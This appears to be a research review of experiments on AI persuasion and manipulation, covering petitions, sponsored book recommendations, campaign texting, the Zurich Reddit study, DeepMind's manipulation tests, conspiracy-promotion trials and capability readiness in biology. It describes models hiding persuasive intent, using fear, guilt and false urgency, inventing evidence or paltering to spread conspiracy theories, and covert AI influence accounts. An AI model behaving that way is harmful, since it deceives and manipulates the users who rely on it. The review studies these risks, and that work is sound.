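tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

This gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The results rule out a near-perfect correlation between changing minds and getting signatures, but not a moderately strong one. Each version in the first experiment had only about 430 participants, so chance alone could easily move its signing rate by two points, which would hide a weak relationship. The correlation also compares versions of the AI rather than people, so it doesn't show that a person who changed their mind was no more likely to sign.

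Versions that participants said taught them more also changed opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not collect more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). Although there were few versions, there were evidently enough to reveal a strong relationship where one existed.

The second experiment also compared the strategies directly. The table shows the best three and the worst.

| Strategy | What the model did | Effect on signing (points) |
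|---|---|---|
| All combined | Chose freely among the other seven strategies | 23.7 |
| Concrete plans | Had the person decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Growing commitments | Led the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Gave evidence that the cause was important and urgent | 16.2 |

The other four were stirring emotion, describing the person as someone who acts on their values, having them imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what individual actions achieve.

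Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It scored about four points below the average of the other strategies, a somewhat larger gap than chance would usually produce. Giving facts still worked, though, and in the first experiment it got about as many signatures as other prompts did. Facts seem to lose their advantage when the goal is action, so the most effective method for changing opinions won't necessarily be the most effective for changing behaviour.

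### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

One possible explanation is that the changes in opinion and the additional signatures came from different people. The conversations changed opinions mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did (those who had rated their support above 5 on a 7-point scale). Supporters don't need to be convinced that child poverty is bad, but they may need a reason to act on it now.

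Strong supporters also have little room to move up the scale, which could produce part of this pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the difference. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

Campaigns have long distinguished persuasion, which wins over people who disagree, from mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. In a two-candidate election, an opponent who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while a supporter who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by one. But mobilisation may be the better use of a campaign's money if it is easier. An experiment that measures only opinions would miss almost all of mobilisation's effect.

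The petition results are weak evidence that AI can also raise turnout. Participants signed within minutes of the conversation, while voters usually have to act days or weeks later, when the effect may have faded. The donation experiment with professional canvassers has the same limitation, because Claude's large lead was no longer detectable when participants made a new donation decision months later.

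### Choosing a book

People also act on AI advice when they shop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people who often read e-books each chose one to keep from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choice would lead to a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books participants named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

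| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, so the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about them. Hiding the intent cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book by about 20 percentage points. The results were similar for models from five companies.

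The labels lowered the share by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Fuller disclosure may have a larger effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people changed their views on British policy issues less when they knew that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Before the conversation, one group saw a card that disclosed this intent and showed the chatbot's exact instructions. The models in the petition experiments hid their intent, so a campaign that openly states its aim might collect fewer signatures.

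Participants in the book experiment could then swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people valued the books the chatbot had steered them to as much as freely chosen ones. But most participants preferred a dollar to their book, so they probably didn't care much which one they got. It may be harder to steer someone who is choosing a laptop with their own money. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, or roughly a seventh, in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books.

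### The exposure problem

A shopper asks the chatbot for help, but a campaign usually has to approach voters who haven't asked for anything. The British persuasion experiments paid participants for conversations that typically lasted 7 to 14 minutes, and few people will give an unknown campaign that much attention without being paid.

The average effect of a campaign on everyone it contacts is

share who have the conversation × effect on those who have it

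Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 2% of them, or 20,000, hold a full conversation with its AI. If those 20,000 move as far as the participants in the contest between AI and expert persuaders, they shift by 12.9 points immediately afterwards and 1.9 points five to ten months later. The average shift across all million people is then 0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points at first and 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.04 points later.

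The American election experiment is a better guide to the effect on votes. Conversations in it raised a candidate's share of stated votes by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Among 20,000 people, that is 280 to 420 votes if the effect doesn't fade, which could decide a very close local race but would be very unlikely to decide a national election. The calculation assumes that people who answer a campaign are as persuadable as paid participants, and that being contacted doesn't affect those who don't answer. But people who answer may already have made up their minds, and some who don't answer may resent the message.

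Reach matters more than skill here. Human persuaders in the same contest moved opinions by 7.3 points, which would average 0.15 points over the million people. Replacing them with the AI would add 0.11 points, while doubling the AI's conversations would add 0.26. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about digital content generally. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

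AI can still matter by helping campaigns reach more people. At 14 minutes each, 20,000 conversations would take human volunteers about 4,700 hours. The computing for an AI to hold them would cost about $1,000, based on a 2025 estimate of five cents per conversation.

Repeated conversations could raise the average effect considerably if later ones renew or add to the effect of the first, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. Influence through chatbots that people already consult, sometimes about politics, could also raise it considerably. If 30% of the million people in the example used a chatbot that moved them by a lasting 1.9 points, the average would be 0.57 points instead of 0.04. However, the company behind the chatbot, or someone who had gained control of it, would have to make it argue for one side. An ordinary answer to a question may also persuade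 much less than a model told to win an argument.

### What does a persuaded voter cost?

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for exposure when comparing AI with ordinary campaigning. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, their chatbots changed opinions on policy issues such as immigration about as much as videos and campaign advertisements did. They then estimated what it would cost to reach people outside a survey.

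The researchers bought advertisements from Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. When participants were not paid, each conversation cost $3.68, including computing. The researchers assumed that 5% of these people would be durably persuaded, which gives $3.68/0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter. Recruiting methods that paid participants lowered this to $48. For video advertisements on YouTube, the researchers estimated $100 per persuaded voter.

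The comparison depends heavily on how much of each method's effect in a survey carries over to real life. Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect and advertisements only 1%, the lowest estimate they had collected from 12 experts. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of the advertisements from $100 to about $7. If chatbot conversations kept only half of their effect, their cost would double to between $96 and $148. The researchers acknowledge that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did. The figures also count a change of opinion on a policy as a persuaded voter, although someone can change their mind about the minimum wage and still vote as before.

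Today's AI models are probably more persuasive than the chatbots tested in this research. Those chatbots aimed for rapport and empathy and wrote about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation. The models that beat the champion debaters wrote more than that in a single message.

Getting people to talk to the chatbot was the larger obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement that offered payment, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing this advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes.

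### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

American campaigns have since begun to use AI to text with voters. The campaign supplies approved material, such as speeches and policy pages, and the AI takes over when a voter replies. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Convos, one firm that sells this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached roughly half its target of 100 for the year.

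The reported share of texts that lead to a conversation is somewhat below the 2% in the illustration. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, reports that about 400 (1.7%) of the 23,000 people it texted had a conversation with the AI. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, claims more than 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts (about 1.2%). KERA News reports the firm's estimate that 5% to 10% of people respond to texts, so most replies presumably don't lead to a conversation.

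The length of these conversations is less certain. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told KERA News that 10% to 20% of people who respond exchange ten or more texts. CBS News reported his claim as 10% to 20% staying for at least an hour. Both could be true, but people who text occasionally over an hour aren't paying attention for the whole hour. The firm also has an interest in making voters sound engaged.

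None of these figures shows whether the conversations changed a vote. The campaigns can see what people write, and Convos scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate. But without a control group, the campaigns can't tell which supporters were persuaded and which already agreed.

The usual test would be to text a random half of the voters and survey everyone later, but low response rates make the effect almost impossible to detect this way. If opinions vary as much as in the invented example at the start (a standard deviation of 20 points), a campaign would need about four million survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.04 points. It could instead text everyone and randomise only those who reply, so that some talk with the persuasive AI and others with one that discusses something unrelated. About 1,700 people in each group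 would then be enough to detect the lasting shift of 1.9 points, so Vector's 35,000 conversations would have been ample.

Voters may also hold a campaign's use of AI against it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged campaigns more harshly both for using AI and for trying to persuade. However, they only imagined being contacted, and people may react differently to a real text.

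### Influence operations

Covert influence operations face the same difficulty reaching people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts against new data centres in the United States. OpenAI banned the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the radio station WDBO, it outlines nine cases in which groups created hundreds of fake social media accounts to spread the same political view.

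These reports are good evidence that political actors use AI for this purpose, but poor evidence that it works. A developer can see what an operation writes with its model, but usually not who reads the posts or believes them. It also sees only the operations it catches. In an earlier case, reported by the security website CISO2CISO, Anthropic found that none of an operation's content went viral, though the operation had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, perhaps only by liking their posts.

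Most of this activity, such as publishing posts from fake accounts, also differs from what the experiments tested, which was long conversations with people who had agreed to listen.

### The Reddit experiment

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how University of Zurich researchers tried to measure AI persuasion in a real online community. They used AI-run accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their mind award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the researchers planned to tell the forum only after it ended, so members could not agree or refuse to take part.

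For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout contest. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and the software posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to receive one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies earned a delta 17% of the time. Replies tailored to the author's age, politics and other traits, which a model had guessed from their past posts, earned one 18% of the time. Replies from a model trained to write like the forum's members earned one 9% of the time. The rate for ordinary users was 3%.

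The comparison with ordinary users is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. They filtered out posts that required recent knowledge, and the rest may have been easier to argue against. The human rate also includes careless replies, while each AI reply was the best of 16. The AI also beat most of the forum's experienced commenters, but that comparison was not randomised either.

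The researchers also discarded deleted posts, which left 478 of 1,061. If users were more likely to delete a post when nobody had changed their mind, this would inflate the AI's success rate, though it probably can't explain all of it. Even if none of the deleted posts would have earned a delta, the generic replies would still have succeeded about 8% of the time, assuming posts were deleted at the same rate in all three groups.

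People also award deltas in public, on a forum where they come to have their views challenged, and a delta may mean only that the person conceded one point. The researchers didn't measure opinions before and after, or check whether the change lasted.

The comparison among the three kinds of AI reply is more trustworthy because it was randomised. Like the political experiments, it found almost no benefit from using personal data. The study also shows that AI arguments can win concessions from people who weren't paid to listen, though these people had asked for arguments on a forum.

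## How is manipulation told apart from persuasion and tested?

Suppose a chatbot talks a man out of a sensible investment. It may have given him honest arguments or frightened him with warnings it made up. Comparing only his opinions before and after the conversation would show the same effect either way. To test for manipulation, researchers have to decide what makes influence manipulative and find a way to observe that.

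### Four criteria and two awkward cases

A common criterion is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls influence manipulative if it deliberately gets around or weakens someone's ability to reason, and counts deception as a special case. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and works only if they hold up when the listener examines them.

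Another criterion is that manipulators exploit a weakness, such as fear, grief or a common error of judgement. They can do this without lying, as when a salesman takes advantage of a widow's grief by visiting her the week after the funeral.

Some definitions also require a hidden intention, but others, such as the philosopher Michael Klenk's, don't. In the title of an article, Klenk describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless". He considers manipulators careless because they don't care whether their method gives the other person good reasons, as long as it works.

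Finally, some definitions require a harmful result. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of its study, similarly describes manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, but the study treats manipulation as a wrong even when it fails.

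These criteria can classify the same message differently. A company's chatbot might tell a customer a dozen true things in favour of its sleep supplement but not mention that it makes many people groggy in the morning. Another chatbot might falsely tell a man that his insurer will drop him unless he has his blood pressure checked, and when he goes, his doctor finds a serious problem in time.

| Criterion | One-sided truths about the supplement | Helpful lie about the insurer |
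|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason | Unclear: she reasons, but from a biased selection | Yes, if deception counts, though he reasons correctly from a false premise |
| Exploits a weakness | Perhaps: she can't tell what is missing | Yes: he fears losing his insurance |
| Hides intent | Not if she knows the seller runs the chatbot | Hides the lie, but not the aim |
| Harmful result | Only if the supplement is bad for her | No |

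The lie was fine judged by its result, but the man could reasonably resent it. A ban on false statements would cover the lie but not the seller, whose customer may be just as badly misled. Klenk's criterion covers both cases, but applying it requires knowing what a persuader cares about, which is hard to establish for a language model. One-sidedness alone can't make persuasion manipulative, or every defence lawyer would be a manipulator. Lawyers may argue one side because everyone in court knows their role and hears the other side.

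Akbulut and colleagues measure the method and the result separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Efficacy is how well the model changes beliefs and behaviour.

### Nine experiments in three countries

The researchers tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the United Kingdom, the United States or India). Participants gave an initial opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three groups:

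- The non-AI baseline group turned over cards with arguments for one side, such as six reasons to let the police use live facial recognition.
- The "non-explicit steering" group exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. It had a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour a risky fund, but its instructions forbade it to invent information or deceive.
- The "explicit steering" group talked with a model that had the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

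In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects.

Participants who initially disagreed with the model's or the cards' position counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. The others counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

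The researchers also measured behaviour. Participants could sign a petition or ask to consult a financial or health adviser. They could also donate part of a bonus, stake an extra dollar on their investment strategy, or give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

Each cell in the table gives three percentages, for the cards, the model with only a goal, and the model with manipulative instructions.

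| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Strengthened their view | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Signed or asked for an adviser | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Gave up or staked money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed beliefs significantly more than the cards did. The largest effect on changing sides was in finance, where the paper reports an odds ratio of 3.44. An odds ratio compares odds rather than numbers of people, and the manipulative model changed less than twice as many minds as the cards did (65% compared with 35%).

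Effects on behaviour were smaller. The model increased petition signatures and the share of people who staked their dollar, but it did not significantly increase donations or requests for a financial adviser. In health, it had no clear effect on behaviour.

The cards were also one-sided, so these figures show how much more a conversation with the model achieved than a one-sided text did, rather than the model's whole effect. They also include changes of mind due to good arguments. The difference between the two versions of the model is therefore the best available estimate of what manipulation added.

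### Do manipulative tactics work?

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- making false promises
- applying pressure to conform
- creating false urgency or scarcity

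The model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when given manipulative instructions, and in 8.8% when given only a goal.

The exact rates are uncertain because it is hard to decide what counts as an appeal to fear, for example. The checking model was right about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of difficult ones. When experts labelled a small sample of difficult replies, they agreed with the checking model only a little more often than chance (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement) and with laypeople slightly less often than chance. Still, these errors probably can't explain a difference as large as 9% versus 30%.

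Manipulative instructions more than tripled the model's use of these tactics but did little to improve its success. Only three of the 12 comparisons between the two versions of the model showed a significant difference, and two of those were in health, where the version given only a goal did unusually badly. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't consistently predict how well it succeeds.

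Still, the version with manipulative instructions did at least slightly better in all 12 comparisons, which suggests the tactics have a small benefit. About 70% of its replies contained none of them, so a model that used them more consistently might do better, or might put people off. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy experiments, so nobody knows how many the model used in finance and health.

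Participants were less likely to side with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on institutions. But the model may have appealed to fear and guilt because participants were already resisting. Some of the associations may also be due to chance, because there were so many tactics and outcomes.

### Other subjects and other countries

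The model's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another. They suspect that safety training made the model follow its instructions more rigidly in the health conversations, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there.

But some of the difference is due to the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and 58% of the people who read them strengthened their view, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The manipulative version of the model strengthened more people's views in health (59%) than in finance (49%). King's statement that the AI was least effective on health is therefore true relative to the cards but doubtful in absolute terms.

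One model is also too few to test whether success in one domain predicts success in another. In the study, the size of the effect varied by subject, so a developer shouldn't estimate the risk in finance from a test on health. But a model that manipulates better than other models in health might also do so in finance, just as models that do well on one exam tend to do well on others. Researchers would have to give several models the same tests to find out.

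Results varied by country on every outcome. In the paper's table of results, India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while those two countries differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act or pay, even though they were less likely to strengthen their views.

These comparisons include everyone in each country, even the third who saw only the cards, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the tasks as a whole, but not whether the AI's advantage was larger or smaller there. Indian participants may be more willing to donate or to accept an adviser, and they also judged different policies. Still, the study gives no reason to assume that a British result would hold in India.

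### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Most conspiracy theories are false, so experiments on them can show whether a model moves people towards the truth or away from it. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of messages, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

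On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversations reduced belief by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of participants ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not measurably faded two months later, unlike the effects on political opinions. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview.

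In September 2026, the researchers corrected the study's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The main analysis now covers 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still finds a reduction of about 20%. The effects reported in points come from the original analysis, so they may be somewhat inaccurate.

These conversations look like rational persuasion. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, and a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines either, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI* that belief also falls when people think they are talking with a human.

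Similar conversations can also spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

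| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the models increased belief in a theory about as effectively as they reduced it. These experiments had no control group, but in earlier studies people who talked with an AI about something else hardly changed their beliefs. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard version argued for the theory 97% of the time when told to. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the model's propensity to mislead people, as well as its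 ability to persuade them.

The experiment that required accurate arguments is close to the imagined case of the supplement seller. In 15% of the conversations, the model didn't really argue for the theory. In the rest, it achieved 64% of the standard version's effect, even though only about 6% of its claims overall were clearly false. The researchers call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering", and a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would miss most of it.

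When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, about 12% of its supporting claims were clearly false, compared with 4.5% for the standard version. It reduced belief in the theories no more than the standard version did, so the extra falsehoods don't seem to have helped. The comparison is rough because the two versions talked to separately recruited groups.

After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. Another AI, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. An immediate, detailed correction therefore reversed the damage, but someone who picks up a conspiracy theory from a chatbot at home will rarely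 get one. The study also didn't check how long the effect of the correction lasted.

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they would be to share them. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised it by no more than 9 points with any model, and these increases could be due to chance.

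### Persuasion without instructions

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that has not been instructed to persuade them. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined what models do without such instructions. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and simulated 6,000 conversations between a user and one of five models. For comparison, some conversations included instructions to persuade. Another language model then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies, using a list of 40.

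Without instructions to persuade, AI used at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Of 372 popular human replies to the same posts, 63.4% contained at least one.

The most common persuasion technique, found in 69% of the models' replies, was "logical appeal". If giving a reason counts as persuasion, almost any useful answer is persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues used a much narrower list of techniques in their own simulated conversations. When they told Gemini only to help the user decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. The difference between 1.9% and nearly 100% probably reflects what the researchers counted more than how the models behaved.

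When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%. Experiments that use persuasive instructions may therefore exaggerate how strongly ordinary chatbots push people towards a conclusion. In conversations about mental health, however, 53% of replies offered encouragement, compared with about 20% overall. The researchers worry that this encouragement could confirm harmful beliefs, but they counted techniques and didn't measure their effects on users.

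### What researchers can't do to volunteers

The most direct test of dangerous manipulation would be whether a model can persuade people to hand over their savings or stop taking their medication, but no ethics committee should approve it. In the DeepMind experiments, participants could lose at most a few dollars, and they had to watch a video and pass a quiz about the study before leaving. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, the researchers warned participants in the consent form that information might be inaccurate, and didn't ask anyone to publish a post promoting a conspiracy theory.

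Results from such tests may not hold when the stakes are high, and it is unclear whether manipulation would then work better or worse. People with a lot to lose may take more time, check the facts or ask a relative. But they may also be ill, lonely or in debt, and so easier to frighten. The DeepMind results weakly suggest that people become more careful when they have to pay. In policy, the manipulative version beat the cards by 18 points at getting people to change sides, but by only 3 points at getting them to donate. However, whether someone gives up part of a three-dollar bonus is weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

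A single conversation also can't show what a model could achieve over months with someone who relies on it for company. Akbulut and colleagues did not test highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, who may be most at risk and are the hardest to justify exposing to manipulation.

Simulated people can't be harmed, but they are a poor substitute for real ones, as were the simulated patients in the Oxford trial. When instructed to manipulate people, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real participants.

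According to King, Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Researchers could also vary the stakes within the range that ethics committees allow. If a model's advantage stays the same when the bonus rises from one dollar to ten and then to fifty, it is somewhat safer to assume that it would persist with larger sums. If the advantage shrinks or grows at each step, that suggests whether the low-stakes results overstate or understate the advantage at higher stakes.

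## How does doubt about a capability's maturity change a risk estimate?

Researchers can't ethically test the most dangerous kinds of manipulation on volunteers, so assessors must estimate the risk without knowing how mature the capability is. They face the same problem with hacking and with help for people who want to make biological weapons. They can still decide sensibly whether to prepare if they estimate how likely the capability is to be mature and compare the cost of preparing with the harm the capability could do.

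### Readiness levels

Engineers have long had a scale for a technology's maturity. According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin devised a scale of seven technology readiness levels in 1974, and the agency adopted the present nine in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes level 1 as preliminary research on a basic concept. Laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, and at level 9 the technology is part of a product that works in its intended environment.

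Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, adapted the scale to AI. Their levels depend mainly on whether the evidence comes from a laboratory (levels 1 to 4), a realistic or simulated setting (5 and 6), or actual operation (7 to 9). The four stages of maturity correspond roughly to these levels as follows.

| Stage | Nearest levels | Evidence required at those levels |
|---|---|---|
| Shown once | 2 | Exploratory experiments on sample or invented data |
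| Repeatable in tests | 3–4 | Measured results, often on public benchmarks, then components that work together |
| Dependable in trials with users | 5–7 | Realistic data, then use in a larger workflow, then a pilot in the real setting |
| Routine in use | 8–9 | Full qualification, then sustained operation with monitoring for declining performance |

Readiness levels match the four stages only loosely, because the levels rank the settings in which a technology has worked, while the stages rank how regularly a capability works. An AI agent that breaks into a real company once has worked in the operational environment, which arguably puts it at level 7, but nobody knows whether the agent could do it again.

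Readiness levels also suit buyers better than risk assessors. A buyer loses money by rating a technology too highly, and Vasquez and colleagues designed their automatic classifier, a panel of language models, to avoid that error. The panel's chief can lower a rating but can't raise it above the limits the other members have set, and no system can rank higher than its least mature essential part. For an assessor worried about misuse, underrating a technology is the more dangerous error. A criminal can also make up for a system's least mature part by doing that step himself.

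A general-purpose model has no single readiness level. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*, plotted readiness against generality and found high levels only for narrow uses. Many of their ratings are now out of date, but evidence that a model is ready for one use still doesn't show that it is ready for another. Kenyan clinicians used GPT-4o every day to check their notes, while laypeople in the Oxford trial were worse at identifying an illness with a language model than without one. Models can dependably shift opinions measured immediately after a conversation, but most of that effect fades within months, so the capability is less mature for winning elections. A rating such as "level 7" means little unless it specifies the task, users and setting.

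A high readiness level doesn't establish that a system is safe to rely on. *RAIL* describes case studies by Browne and colleagues in which commercially mature systems, at level 9, scored as low as 1 on a scale that also covers factors such as governance and data quality. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on military AI, also argues that the traditional levels give an incomplete picture.

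### When a test overstates the risk

A test can lead an assessor to overestimate or underestimate a capability's maturity. Overestimating it leads to unnecessary safeguards and may keep a useful tool from people, while underestimating it leaves people unprotected.

Tests tend to overstate what a model can do in practice when their tasks are clean and involve no users. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Benchmarks built from the charts and images that scientists select for publication may miss these.

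By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would help beginners in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

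The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The benchmarks were a poor guide to how much the models would help these users.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. With AI, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

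On-screen biology tasks gave a much more alarming result. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of this interval is about as high as the upper end of the laboratory study's interval, though the two studies measured different things. An assessor who had only the on-screen result could easily overestimate how much the same models would help in a laboratory.

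### Why the biology trial is not an all-clear

Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* only that the result gives it some confidence that there was no large effect. Even that conclusion depends on what counts as large. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left too little data to detect anything but a very large difference. The trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

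The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined why participants had failed at assembling DNA. A lack of manual skill, which had looked like the main obstacle, may have mattered less than it first appeared. Before the bench work, participants had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to join. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task. The participants' notebooks showed that many had also requested wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

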